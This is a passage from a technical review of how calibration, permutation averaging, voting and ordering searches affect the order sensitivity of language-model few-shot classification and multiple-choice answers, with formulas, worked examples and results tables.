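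Fei and colleagues tested domain-context calibration on 24 classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt. On average, it improved macro-F1 by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. The gains were largest on tasks whose vocabulary biased the model towards one label. On three such Twitter tasks, GPT-J's macro-F1 was 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with domain-context calibration.

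These gains are hard to interpret as evidence about order because the correction removes the combined effect of example order, label words and vocabulary. On the Twitter tasks, most of the improvement probably came from correcting for vocabulary. A method can raise accuracy a lot without reducing the differences between orderings.

### The average over real cases

Both methods feed the model an unnatural input, which can make its classifications less accurate. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of judging whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" as both the question and the answer, the two texts match, so the model leans towards "yes" for a reason unrelated to its usual bias. On this task, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model of 2023, from 81.2% to 56.9%, and domain-context calibration lowered it to 65.6%.

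Batch calibration uses the real cases instead. If $s_y(x)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives label $y$ for case $x$, the method averages it over a batch of $M$ unlabelled cases and subtracts the average:

$$b_y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_y(x_i), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_y\,[\,s_y(x) - b_y\,].$$

If four reviews have log-odds of Positive of 1.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the uncorrected model classifies all four as positive. Subtracting the average log-odds, 0.9, leaves 1.0, 0.2, −0.4 and −0.8, so two stay positive and two become negative.

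Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tasks, with one example per class. The table gives average accuracy.

| Correction | PaLM 2-S | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4% | 77.8% |
| Domain-context calibration | 65.0% | 76.9% |
| Batch calibration | 74.4% | 81.1% |

About ten unlabelled cases were enough for a good estimate. The method also needs no extra calls to the model, whereas domain-context calibration needs 20 for every prompt. But on two tasks that ask whether two sentences mean the same thing, the method lowered PaLM 2-L's score by about 3 points.

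The researchers also reordered a fixed set of examples on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and found that accuracy with batch calibration hardly changed. This is more encouraging than Lu and colleagues' result with contextual calibration, and it makes sense because real cases should give a better estimate of each ordering's shift than "N/A" does. However, this test covered only one task, and accuracy can stay stable even when many labels change.

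### When the batch really is uneven

Batch calibration cannot distinguish a biased model from a batch in which most examples belong to one class. If all four reviews in the example were actually positive, the correction would introduce two errors.

The same can happen in a large batch. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 positive and 10 negative reviews. It gives 60 of the positive reviews log-odds of +3, the other 30 log-odds of +1, and the negative reviews log-odds of −2. The average is (180 + 30 − 20) / 100 = 1.9. Subtracting this average from every score puts the 30 less obvious positive reviews at −0.9, so the model now classifies them as negative and its accuracy falls from 100% to 70%. This matters in practice because spam, fraud and illicit advertisements are usually rare.

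Zhou and colleagues offer an adjustable version that subtracts $\gamma b_y$ instead of $b_y$. They use labelled cases to choose the strength $\gamma$, where 0 switches the correction off and 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. The adjustable version raised average accuracy on their 13 tasks from 74.3% to 75.3%. It could also limit the damage from uneven classes if the labelled cases have the same mix of classes as the rest.

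Another remedy is to average the model's probabilities within each true class, then average the results. Suppose a prompt holds six positive and two negative examples, and an unbiased model gives Positive a probability of 90% on the positive texts and 10% on the negative ones. The plain average is 70%, which looks like a bias towards Positive, while the average of the two class averages is 50%, which correctly indicates no bias.

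Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, use this average in a method they call leave-one-out calibration. The method removes each example from the prompt in turn, has the model classify it using the remaining examples, and estimates the bias from the results. The user needs no examples beyond those already in the prompt.

This has a drawback for order effects, though, because removing an example changes the order whose effect the method is supposed to measure. Removing the last example from PNPN leaves PNP, which ends with the other label. The estimate therefore mixes the bias of the actual prompt with the biases of slightly different prompts.

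### How much bias remains

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a correction has removed the bias, so Reif and Schwartz measured the bias itself, before and after calibration. Their first measure compares the average label probabilities $\bar p(y)$, again averaged within each true class first, with an even split among the $k$ labels:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} \left|\bar p(y) - \frac{1}{k}\right|.$$

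The second, the relative standard deviation (RSD), compares the accuracy on each class, $a_i$, with the overall accuracy $a$:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{a}\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a_i - a)^2}.$$

BiasScore and RSD can differ greatly. A model that gives every case a 55% probability of "yes" and 45% of "no" has a BiasScore of only 0.05. But it always answers "yes", so on a balanced test it gets every "yes" case right and every "no" case wrong, and its RSD is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. With accuracies of 90% and 70% on the two classes, the RSD would be 0.125.

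Reif and Schwartz tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on 279 tasks. Every model had an RSD of 0.6 or more with at most two examples, and the RSD was still about 0.4 with eight. Contextual calibration improved the accuracy of the Llama 2 models little or not at all, and it made the bias considerably worse in the instruction-tuned versions. Domain-context calibration often helped, but it mostly failed for instruction-tuned models with eight or more examples. Reif and Schwartz suspect that placeholders and jumbled words are too unlike the texts used in instruction tuning. Leave-one-out calibration did best of the three with eight or sixteen examples, though a considerable RSD remained.

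Two orderings can both score zero on either measure and still disagree on many cases, so neither measure tests order sensitivity. To find out whether calibration removes that sensitivity, a researcher has to calibrate the model separately under each ordering and then compare the labels case by case.

### Tests on newer models

Wang and colleagues came closest to this with the order of labels. They reversed the label scale for Qwen3-8B, a small 2025 model, and measured the flip rate with and without contextual calibration. Averaged over five datasets, calibration raised the flip rate by 3.3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. PriDe, a method that estimates a model's preference for each option position by rearranging the options, raised accuracy by 0.9 points but also raised the flip rate by 0.7 points.

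Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the assumption that the model should give every label the same probability for "N/A". Three of the five datasets have a neutral class, and "neutral" is a sensible answer when there is no text. Suppose the model gives "N/A" 60% for neutral and 10% for each of four other labels. If it gives a mild review 50% for neutral and 20% for positive, the corrected scores are 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 for neutral and 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 for positive. The correction ranks positive above neutral because the model gave a sensible answer to "N/A".

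*Label Collapse* compared the methods on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, two ordinary and three that fill in a text over several passes. In 45 of 86 combinations of model and pair of label words, the model, given eight examples, assigned one label to at least 80% of a balanced test set and had accuracy near 50%. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45. Batch calibration restored an even split of labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36.

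In those 36 combinations, the models could still distinguish the two classes, but a uniform shift in their scores had hidden this. In the other nine, the scores did not depend on the query once the shift was removed, so no threshold could have helped. The test set suited batch calibration because it was balanced. Much of the bias came from the label words rather than the order of the examples.

Calibration did worse in a study with more natural labels. In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small, two models from 2024, decide whether extracts from computer logs showed a fault, as half of them did. The researchers called a set-up degenerate if the model reported a fault in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the extracts. Of the 24 set-ups, 11 were degenerate without correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration. For the eight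 set-ups with two fixed examples, the figures were 6, 5 and 6.

Batch calibration can leave such lopsided answers on balanced data because it sets the average log-odds to zero, which doesn't guarantee that half the cases fall on each side. If 90 extracts have log-odds of +1 and ten have −9, the average is already zero, and the model still reports a fault in 90% of them. Patel and colleagues don't report whether their scores were distributed this way.

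None of these tests covers the largest models of 2026. Wang and colleagues measured flip rates for ten of them but did not test calibration on them. Results on small newer models are mixed, so the gains on GPT-3 are a poor guide to how calibration would affect a current model.

### Shifts that differ from case to case

All three corrections subtract a fixed number from each label's score, the same for every case. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can move the boundary between labels but cannot swap the labels on either side of it. In the paper's illustration, a model gets 30% of cases right because its scores mostly favour the wrong label. The best possible shift raises this to 50%, and reversing the scores as well raises it to 80%.

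They therefore fit a slope as well as an offset for each label:

$$L_c(x) = w_c\,m_c(x) + b_c,$$

where $m_c(x)$ is the log-odds of label $c$ against a reference label. A slope of 1 gives an ordinary shift, and a negative slope reverses the scores. To fit the numbers, the method hides some of the prompt's examples and has the model classify them from the others, in several orders. It also penalises corrected answers that differ between these prompts, which addresses order sensitivity directly. On five-class film reviews with eight examples, accuracy for Qwen2-7B rose to 44%, compared with 25% for earlier calibration methods. The researchers attribute this to a negative slope.

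Even so, two reviews with the same scores get the same correction, even if the order affected them differently. Suppose a new ordering raises the log-odds of Positive by 0.6 for half the reviews, perhaps because they resemble a positive example that now comes last, and lowers them by 0.6 for the other half. The average shift is zero, so batch calibration does not correct either shift. Yet every review that was less than 0.6 from the boundary and shifted toward it has changed its label.

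The order of attributes seems to act largely through random shifts that vary from case to case. Such shifts accounted well for the flips that Zhang and colleagues saw in decision models when they moved the columns, and a uniform correction would probably leave most of those flips in place. It is more likely to help with the order of labels, where GPT-6 Luna Decisions strongly prefers the first option, because calibration can measure a shift that is common across cases. If the options differ from question to question, the correction has to apply to positions instead of labels.

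Some applications choose new examples for every query, so the shift caused by the examples also varies by query. A user can measure it each time, but this takes three extra calls per query with Zhao and colleagues' three empty inputs and 20 with domain-context calibration. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that the extra computation can become prohibitive. The measurement also leaves out the query, so it misses any interaction between the query and the order of the examples.

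### Getting the label probabilities

Calibration needs a probability for every label, but many commercial services return only text. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that it also requires a fixed set of labels, which rules out open-ended answers.

Even when the probabilities are available, a label may not be a single token. *Label Collapse* found that some models split "toxic" into "to" and "xic". The probability of "to" alone is misleading because many other words begin that way, and multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens tends to disadvantage long labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version of contextual calibration that normalises the probability of the full label.

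A model that reasons first poses a harder problem. By the time it writes the label, its reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the label's probability is close to 0 or 1 and says little about how doubtful the case was. The relevant probability is an average over every line of reasoning $r$ the model might have produced:

$$P(y \mid x, C) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, C)\,P(y \mid r, x, C).$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, but a user can estimate it by running the same prompt many times and counting the labels. If the true value is 55%, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between 55% and an even split. The estimate for "N/A" has a similar error, which carries over to every case.

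Switching reasoning off may not avoid the problem. Wang and colleagues switched it off for their ten large models, but most of the models still produced hidden text before the one-character answer. Four produced between 156 and 512 tokens of hidden text per sentence. The decision models that Zhang and colleagues tested are easier to calibrate because they return a probability for each permitted label.

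## Tests of averaging over orderings

Permutation averaging runs the same case under several orderings and combines the answers. Unlike calibration, which estimates a bias and then subtracts it, averaging needs no estimate, because a preference for one position helps different labels in different orderings and so tends to cancel. It can also reduce shifts that vary from case to case, which a uniform correction leaves in place. It requires one call to the model for each ordering.

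### Averages and votes

Suppose there are two labels, the content of a case favours the correct one by 0.4 in log-odds, and being listed first adds 1.0 to a label's log-odds. The model then answers correctly only when the correct label is listed first.

| | Right label first | Right label second | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the right label | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 | average 0.4 |
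| Probability of the right label | 0.80 | 0.35 | average 0.58 |
| Vote | right | wrong | tie |

Averaging the log-odds recovers exactly the 0.4 that comes from the content, and the average probability also favours the right label. The vote is tied because it counts every answer equally, however close it was. But a vote needs only the written labels, so it works with services that return no probabilities and with models that reason before answering.

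With more orderings, the three methods can pick different labels. If three orderings give a label log-odds of −1 and a fourth gives +4, the average log-odds of 0.25 favour that label. But its average probability is only 0.45, and the vote goes three to one against the label. When log-odds are averaged, one ordering with extreme log-odds can outweigh several with log-odds closer to zero.

*Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) gives a real example of a vote that fails. The researchers compressed the weights of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters from 16 bits each to 4, then asked it what would be most useful during a power failure. The model answered A under all four rotations of the options, so each option got one vote. Averaging the probabilities picked the correct answer, flashlights and batteries, which averaged 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up.

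Such cases made little difference overall. On 1,200 questions, the three methods' accuracy differed by at most about half a point for the compressed models, which is within the margin of error. However, the researchers broke tied votes by average probability, which a user who sees only written answers cannot do.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Wakayama and Suzuki proved that averaging a predictor over all orderings of its examples never raises its expected squared error, provided the order carries no information. The argument works for any convex loss, meaning one whose graph never curves downward. For such a loss $\ell$ and predictions $p_1, \dots, p_m$ from $m$ orderings, Jensen's inequality gives

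$$\ell\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\right) \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(p_j).$$

In the two-label case, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.42, which average 0.23, while the averaged probability has an error of 0.18. If the order carries no information, a user who picks one ordering arbitrarily can expect the average loss across orderings, so averaging the probabilities cannot do worse in expectation. The negative logarithm of the correct label's probability is also convex in the log-odds, so averaging log-odds gives the same guarantee for that loss.

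The theorem does not guarantee that averaging beats the best single ordering, which had an error of 0.04 in this case. It also does not guarantee higher accuracy, because accuracy does not correspond to a convex loss. Suppose three orderings give the right label probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of the three orderings pick the right label, but the average probability is 0.40, so averaging picks the wrong one. The squared error still falls, from a mean of 0.405 across the three orderings to 0.36 for the average.

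### Which orderings to use

Averaging over every ordering takes 24 calls for four examples and 40,320 for eight, so users need a smaller set of orderings. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) compares three such sets: the original order with its reversal, the rotations, and random samples of the same sizes.

The rotations of ABCD are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. They put each item in each position once, so a fixed preference for one position helps all items equally. Randomly sampled orderings achieve this only approximately. With four random orderings of four items, there is a 32% chance that a given item never comes first.

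Rotations have the drawback of keeping most neighbours together. B directly follows A in three of the four rotations of ABCD, but in only a quarter of all orderings. For few-shot examples with labels in the order PPNN, the rotations are PPNN, PNNP, NNPP and NPPN. Each label comes last twice, which balances a recency effect, but the labels never alternate, as they would in PNPN or NPNP.

The result of averaging over rotations also depends on the starting order. Four items have six separate sets of rotations, and 20 labels have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷. To measure this effect, Khan and colleagues compared the four rotations of each option list with the four rotations of its reversal. With a single ordering from each set, the uncompressed 0.6-billion-parameter model gave different answers to 42% of questions, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 28%. After averaging within each set, the answers still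 differed on 19% and 15% of questions.

Averaging over an order and its reversal takes the fewest model runs, but it cancels only some biases. With four options, reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so averaging removes a preference that declines steadily from A to D. A preference for the two ends over the middle remains, because an option at one end moves to the other. Ok and colleagues found that, on four-option questions, the part of a model's letter preference that remained after this averaging was on average about half as large as the whole preference.

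A test of this method on open models multiplied each option's probabilities under the two orders, which ranks the options the same way as averaging their logarithms. On questions with at least three options, accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, and about a third of the questions whose answers had changed with the order of the options stopped changing. But the share of questions with the same wrong answer under every rotation of the options rose by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these newly stable errors, the model had already chosen that wrong option most often before averaging. Averaging therefore tends to produce the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct.

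PriDe, which corrects for the model's estimated preference for each answer letter, raised accuracy by only 0.5 points and hardly changed the flip rate. But it narrowed the accuracy gap between positions of the correct answer from 16.7 points to 9.6, compared with 8.2 for the reversal method. Applying PriDe and then the reversal method reduced the gap to 5.3 points.

### Votes on multiple-choice questions

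Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, tested voting across option orders in a system that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to answer questions about research papers. On 50 multiple-choice questions, the system had chosen the last option 22 times. Chauhan asked each question with the options in their original order, reversed and rotated, and took a majority vote. If all three answers differed, the system kept the answer from the original order.

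Accuracy rose from 84% to 92% because the vote changed four answers, all from wrong to right. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, all four would be improvements once in 16 trials. On a separate development set, the vote changed two answers and corrected both, but Chauhan adopted the method because of that result, so it is weaker evidence. The test had no control in which the model answered three times in the same order. The software offered no way to set the temperature, so repetition alone could have corrected some answers.

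*A, B, C, or Stable?* tests a majority vote over four rotations on a much larger set of 1,140 exam questions from MMLU. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | One order | Vote | Reasoning, one order | Reasoning, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 82.1 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 75.2 | 75.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 61.9 | 65.6 | 70.7 |

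Without reasoning, voting added between 0.3 and 2.8 points but required four times as many calls. In every model, a single call with reasoning did at least as well as a vote over four calls without it, though reasoning also makes each call longer. Part of Claude's gain from voting may be unrelated to order, because the researchers could not score 35 of its single-order answers and counted them as wrong, whereas the vote produced an answer to every question.

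These tests compare several calls with a single call, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from changing the order. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) compared changing the input order between calls with keeping it fixed, using 16 calls in each condition. On a word-sorting task, Qwen3.5-4B's majority answer was correct 21.1 percentage points more often when the order changed. Individual answers were correct about equally often in both conditions.

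The gain came from spreading the errors across different wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, no usable answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Li and Li calculate that a vote over 16 calls is right in only 7.4% of cases if the wrong answer is always the same, but in 88.7% if the errors are divided equally among 32 different wrong answers.

Classification leaves less room to spread errors over different wrong answers, because a short label list contains few of them. With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so changing the order can help a vote only by giving the right label a majority more often.

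### Long label lists and few-shot examples

Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, ran the test closest to ordinary classification. Five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters sorted 799 requests from bank customers into 20 types and 300 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The simpler method averaged log probabilities over the 20 rotations of the label list and corrected for an estimated preference for each position.

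The longer method, IJev, first sorts the labels by the model's rating of how well each one fits on its own. It then averages over the rotations of that list, sorts the labels again by the result and repeats this for 20 rounds. The table shows averages over the five models, with the flip rate for one random shuffle of the original list.

| Method | Readings of the list | Bank requests: accuracy | Flip rate | Newsgroups: accuracy | Flip rate |
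|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 72.1% | 26.4% | 63.2% | 25.5% |
| Rotations | 20 | 76.7% | 11.1% | 65.1% | 13.3% |
| IJev | 400 | 77.6% | 0% | 66.1% | 0% |

IJev's flip rate is zero by design because it discards the user's order before it starts. Using a single alphabetical order for the labels would also give a flip rate of zero, but it wouldn't remove the model's bias toward certain positions. The rotations gave most of the gain in accuracy, although the position correction may have contributed.

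Averaging over orderings has been tested less on few-shot examples. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) measured the accuracy of majority votes over orderings of four and ten examples, but it did so to compare how sensitive different kinds of model are to order, not to test voting as a correction. It used all 24 orderings of four examples, but only a sample of the roughly 3.6 million orderings of ten.

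Canceling a simple recency effect should take only two model calls. If the last example's label gains 0.8 in log-odds, averaging the log-odds from the orderings PPNN and NNPP removes the shift. The particular review in last place would still influence the result, and averaging out that influence would take more orderings.

### How many orderings are enough

If each ordering shifts a case's log-odds by an independent random amount, averaging over $m$ orderings divides the typical shift by $\sqrt{m}$. The number of cases close enough to the boundary to flip falls roughly in proportion. Averaging over four orderings would cut the flips to about a half, and averaging over 16 would cut them to about a quarter.

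*Judged in Company* (2026) gives similar estimates for models that judge several items in one prompt. If only the order of the items mattered, averaging the scores would leave 46% to 49% of the flips after five orderings and 34% to 37% after nine. A majority vote would leave 54% to 58% after five and 42% to 45% after nine. In the actual runs, averaging over nine orderings left 49% to 60% of the flips, because a verdict also depended on which other items were in the prompt. Likewise, reordering few-shot examples cannot remove the effect of which examples were chosen.

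Accuracy gains also shrink quickly as orderings are added. For the two uncompressed models that Khan and colleagues tested, averaging over two orderings raised accuracy by 3.5 and 3.2 points, and averaging over all four rotations raised it by 5.3 and 3.8. The compressed 0.6-billion-parameter model, which had a much stronger preference for one position, gained 12.6 points from four rotations and was still improving at the fourth. With 3-bit weights it performed at chance, and averaging raised its accuracy only from 25% to 26%, because averaging can't help unless the model can still partly tell right answers from wrong ones.

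The three Qwen models in Zhang's test gained 0.5 to 0.8 points on the bank requests when the number of readings rose from 20 to 400, a difference that could be chance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the time per request rose from 0.6 seconds to 12, compared with 0.03 for a single order. Its average log loss improved clearly, however, from 4.30 with one order to 2.48 with rotations and 1.69 with IJev. This fits the theorem, which concerns loss rather than accuracy.

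Voting can stop once no other label can catch up, which saves calls without changing the outcome. For example, if 16 calls are planned and the first nine all return the same label, the other seven can't change the result. Li and Li found that this rule saved 28% to 30% of the calls.

### Disagreement as a warning

Labels flip mostly in doubtful cases, so a user could use disagreement between orderings to choose which cases to check. For a typical model and benchmark in Ok and colleagues' tests, when a question whose answer flipped was paired at random with one whose answer stayed the same, the flipped question had the smaller gap between the probabilities of its top two options 85% of the time.

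Disagreement between rotations is only a rough guide to error. Khan and colleagues scored each answer by how many of the four rotations agreed with it, then computed the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. Agreement reached 0.70 for the smaller uncompressed model and 0.80 for the larger. The model's own probability in a single order was almost as good, at 0.69 and 0.78, and required a quarter of the calls. For the smaller model after compression, agreement reached 0.65, compared with 0.56 for the model's own probability. Disagreement is therefore most useful when a model's confidence is unreliable or the service does not provide it.

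Averaged probabilities already reflect some of this disagreement. With a single order, the smaller uncompressed model gave its chosen answer an average probability of 68% but was right only 49% of the time. Averaging over four rotations lowered that probability to 58% and raised accuracy to 55%.

Agreement between orderings can still be misleading. If a model is equally likely to give either of two labels under each ordering, four independent answers will all agree one time in eight. A model can also give the same wrong answer under every ordering, which reordering cannot reveal. When answers differ between orderings, the majority answer is not always the better one. *Judged in Company* compared the majority verdict from 15 batches with the verdict on the same item judged alone. Where the two differed, the majority matched the human label more than half the time in only four of the ten comparisons.

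## Tests of choosing an ordering and of order-invariant models

Averaging over orderings multiplies the compute needed to classify each case. It takes less compute to find one good ordering of the examples and reuse it, or to change the model so that order no longer matters.

### Test inputs written by the model

Finding a good ordering normally takes labelled cases on which to compare the candidates. Lu and colleagues wanted a method for users who have none, so they had the model write its own test inputs. With four examples, the method works like this:

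1. Put the examples in each of the 24 orderings and let the model continue the text. It tends to add another example in the same format, such as an invented film review with a label.
2. Pool the invented inputs and discard their labels, which may be wrong.
3. Have the model classify every pooled input under every ordering.
4. Score each ordering by the entropy of its predictions, and keep the four orderings with the highest scores.

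Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes. The researchers tried two scores. The first, GlobalE, uses the share $p_m^v$ of the inputs that get label $v$ under ordering $m$:

$$\text{GlobalE}_m = -\sum_v p_m^v \log p_m^v.$$

The second, LocalE, uses the probability $p_{i,m}^v$ that the model gives to label $v$ for input $i$, and averages over all the inputs $D$:

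$$\text{LocalE}_m = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i \sum_v -p_{i,m}^v \log p_{i,m}^v.$$

If the model labels 12 of 24 inputs positive, GlobalE is 0.69, the maximum for two labels, and if it labels 22 positive, GlobalE is 0.29. LocalE is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one label for every input. An input with probabilities of 70% and 30% contributes 0.61, and one with 99% and 1% contributes 0.06.

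Compared with the average ordering, GlobalE raised scores by 13% in relative terms across eleven tasks and LocalE by 9.6%, a considerable improvement in 2021. GlobalE raised the average score from 61.8% to 69.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, but only from 80.6% to 81.7% for the largest model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 also had less room to improve, since the four orderings that did best on the evaluation data itself averaged 84.2%.

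High entropy doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that guesses at random between two labels gets the maximum GlobalE. The method worked because most bad orderings pushed nearly all the answers towards one label. It also assumes that the classes are about equally common, which is wrong for tasks such as spam detection.

Two later comparisons don't settle how well Lu and colleagues' method works on newer models, because neither clearly tested the method as proposed. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, found that GlobalE barely changed the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and added about 1 point for Llama-3.1-8B. However, they describe GlobalE and LocalE as favouring orderings that make the model confident, the reverse of the original rule. Bhope and colleagues tested a version of LocalE that picks the ordering with the median entropy.

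### Searching with labelled cases

A user with labelled cases can try many orderings and keep the one that scores best. In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues compared up to 128 random orderings on up to 1,000 labelled development cases, then measured the best one's accuracy on separate test cases. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orderings was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the ordering that did best on the test cases. About 250 development cases worked nearly as well as 1,000.

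The 98% figure overstates the value of the search, because an average ordering often comes close to the best one too. On DBPedia, Llama-3.2-3B scored 77.9% on average, 79.5% with the chosen ordering and 80.1% with the best, so the average was already 97% of the maximum. The gain over the average ordering is a fairer measure. Across the 36 combinations of model and classification task for which the paper gives these figures, the median gain from searching all 128 orderings was 3 percentage points. The largest gain was 31 points, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that did so badly on DBPedia. In one combination, the chosen ordering was 0.9 points worse than average.

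Li and colleagues found that the best ordering for one collection of maths problems, MATH, did not carry over to another, GSM8K. It scored 40.0% on GSM8K, the same as the GSM8K average, while the best ordering for GSM8K scored 43.9%. This is unsurprising, because a rule such as "fifth first, then second" moves unrelated problems in the two datasets. Transfer would be more plausible between classification tasks with the same number of classes, where such a rule also fixes the sequence of labels, but the researchers did not test that.

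Trying 32 orderings on 250 cases takes 8,000 classifications, but after that each new case needs only one. The user must repeat the search for every new task and probably for every new model, since Lu and colleagues found that orderings that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

### Learning which orderings work

Random search becomes less efficient as the number of orderings grows. Batorski and Swoboda therefore learn from the orderings they have already tried. They give each example $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and build an ordering one place at a time, choosing among the remaining examples with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The probability of a complete ordering $\pi$ is

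$$P(\pi \mid \theta) = \prod_{r=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_r}}}{\sum_{j \in R_r} e^{\theta_j}},$$

where $\pi_r$ is the example in place $r$ and $R_r$ is the set of examples not yet placed. Statisticians call this a Plackett–Luce distribution. If $e^{\theta}$ is 4 for example A, 2 for B and 1 for C, the ordering ABC has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3 = 38%, and CBA has 1/7 × 2/6 = 5%.

All the scores start equal. In each of 15 rounds, the method draws 15 orderings, measures their accuracy on labelled cases, and shifts the scores towards the best three. It then draws ten orderings from the final distribution and keeps the one that does best on held-out cases. A single set of scores can't represent a preference such as "if A comes first, B should come second", so one version combines four sets.

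The table gives average accuracy on five classification tasks. The learned method shown is the version with four sets of scores, and "random search" tried the same number of orderings. Both used a pool of 1,000 labelled cases. The "label frequencies" method used no labelled cases beyond the examples. It evaluates orderings using the model's predictions on unlabelled cases and the known frequency of each label.

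| Model and number of examples | Original order | Label frequencies | Random search | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 | 73.4 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 73.3 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 76.9 |
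| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 73.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.9 |

About two thirds of the gain came from random search, and learning added the rest. With four examples the two methods nearly tied, because 235 draws are more than enough to cover all 24 orderings. The label-frequency method did almost as well as random search, which suggests that much of the gain from searching comes from avoiding orderings that push the answers towards one label.

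The gains also depended heavily on the task. With 16 examples, the learned ordering raised Llama's accuracy from 84.1% to 93.2% on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, but only from 92.1% to 92.8% on film reviews. The search also takes a lot of computation, about 180,000 classifications if every ordering is scored on all 800 cases in the training part of the pool. Someone with 1,000 labelled cases might do better to use more of them as examples, or to train a small conventional classifier.

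### A choice for each query

OptiSeq, the method of Bhope and colleagues, needs no labelled cases because it makes a new choice for every query. The model first answers the query under every ordering of the examples. The method then removes the examples from the prompt and measures how probable the model finds each of those answers from the instruction and the query alone. For an answer $o_k$ made up of tokens $x_{1k}, \dots, x_{nk}$, the score is

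$$\Phi_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_{ik} \mid \text{instruction and query},\, x_{1k}, \dots, x_{(i-1)k}),$$

and the answer with the highest score wins.

With three examples, OptiSeq was about 6 points more accurate on classification than a random ordering. It needs six answers per query, one for each ordering, plus the rescoring. Bhope and colleagues processed the six prompts together in 16.9 seconds, compared with 13.4 seconds for one prompt. But four examples require 24 answers and five require 120. A version that needs fewer answers always puts the example most similar to the query first, which leaves only two orderings of three examples. It gained about 3.6 points.

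OptiSeq chooses among answers, although the researchers describe it as choosing an ordering. Whatever order the user starts from, the method tries the same six orderings and gets the same candidates, so the final label should not depend on the user's order. The method is therefore closely related to permutation averaging. The researchers did not compare it with a majority vote over the same six answers, which would show whether the rescoring helps. The rescoring also ignores the examples, so if they teach the model an unusual meaning for a label, the last step still relies on the ordinary meaning. It also tends to favour short labels, because the score sums the log probabilities of the tokens.

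### Ordering by class size

Ordering the examples by a fixed rule would take less computation than any search for a good order. *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compares rules based on how common each class is in the dataset. The most common class came either first or last, and the examples were either grouped by class or alternated between classes. Every arrangement used the same examples, two or three from each class.

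Alternating classes from largest to smallest did slightly better on average than a random order. The average F1 score over four datasets rose from 0.726 to 0.741 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.786 to 0.791 for Mixtral-8x7B and from 0.786 to 0.793 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Class size probably doesn't explain these gains. In one of the four datasets the two classes are exactly equal, so "largest first" is an arbitrary choice, and two others are close to balanced. Only the dataset of emotions in tweets is clearly uneven, and there the rule beat a random order by 0.001 to 0.006. The biggest improvement, from 0.732 to 0.778, came with the smaller Llama model on sarcasm detection, where the classes make up 54% and 46% of the data. The rule may have worked there because it happened to put the right label last for that model.

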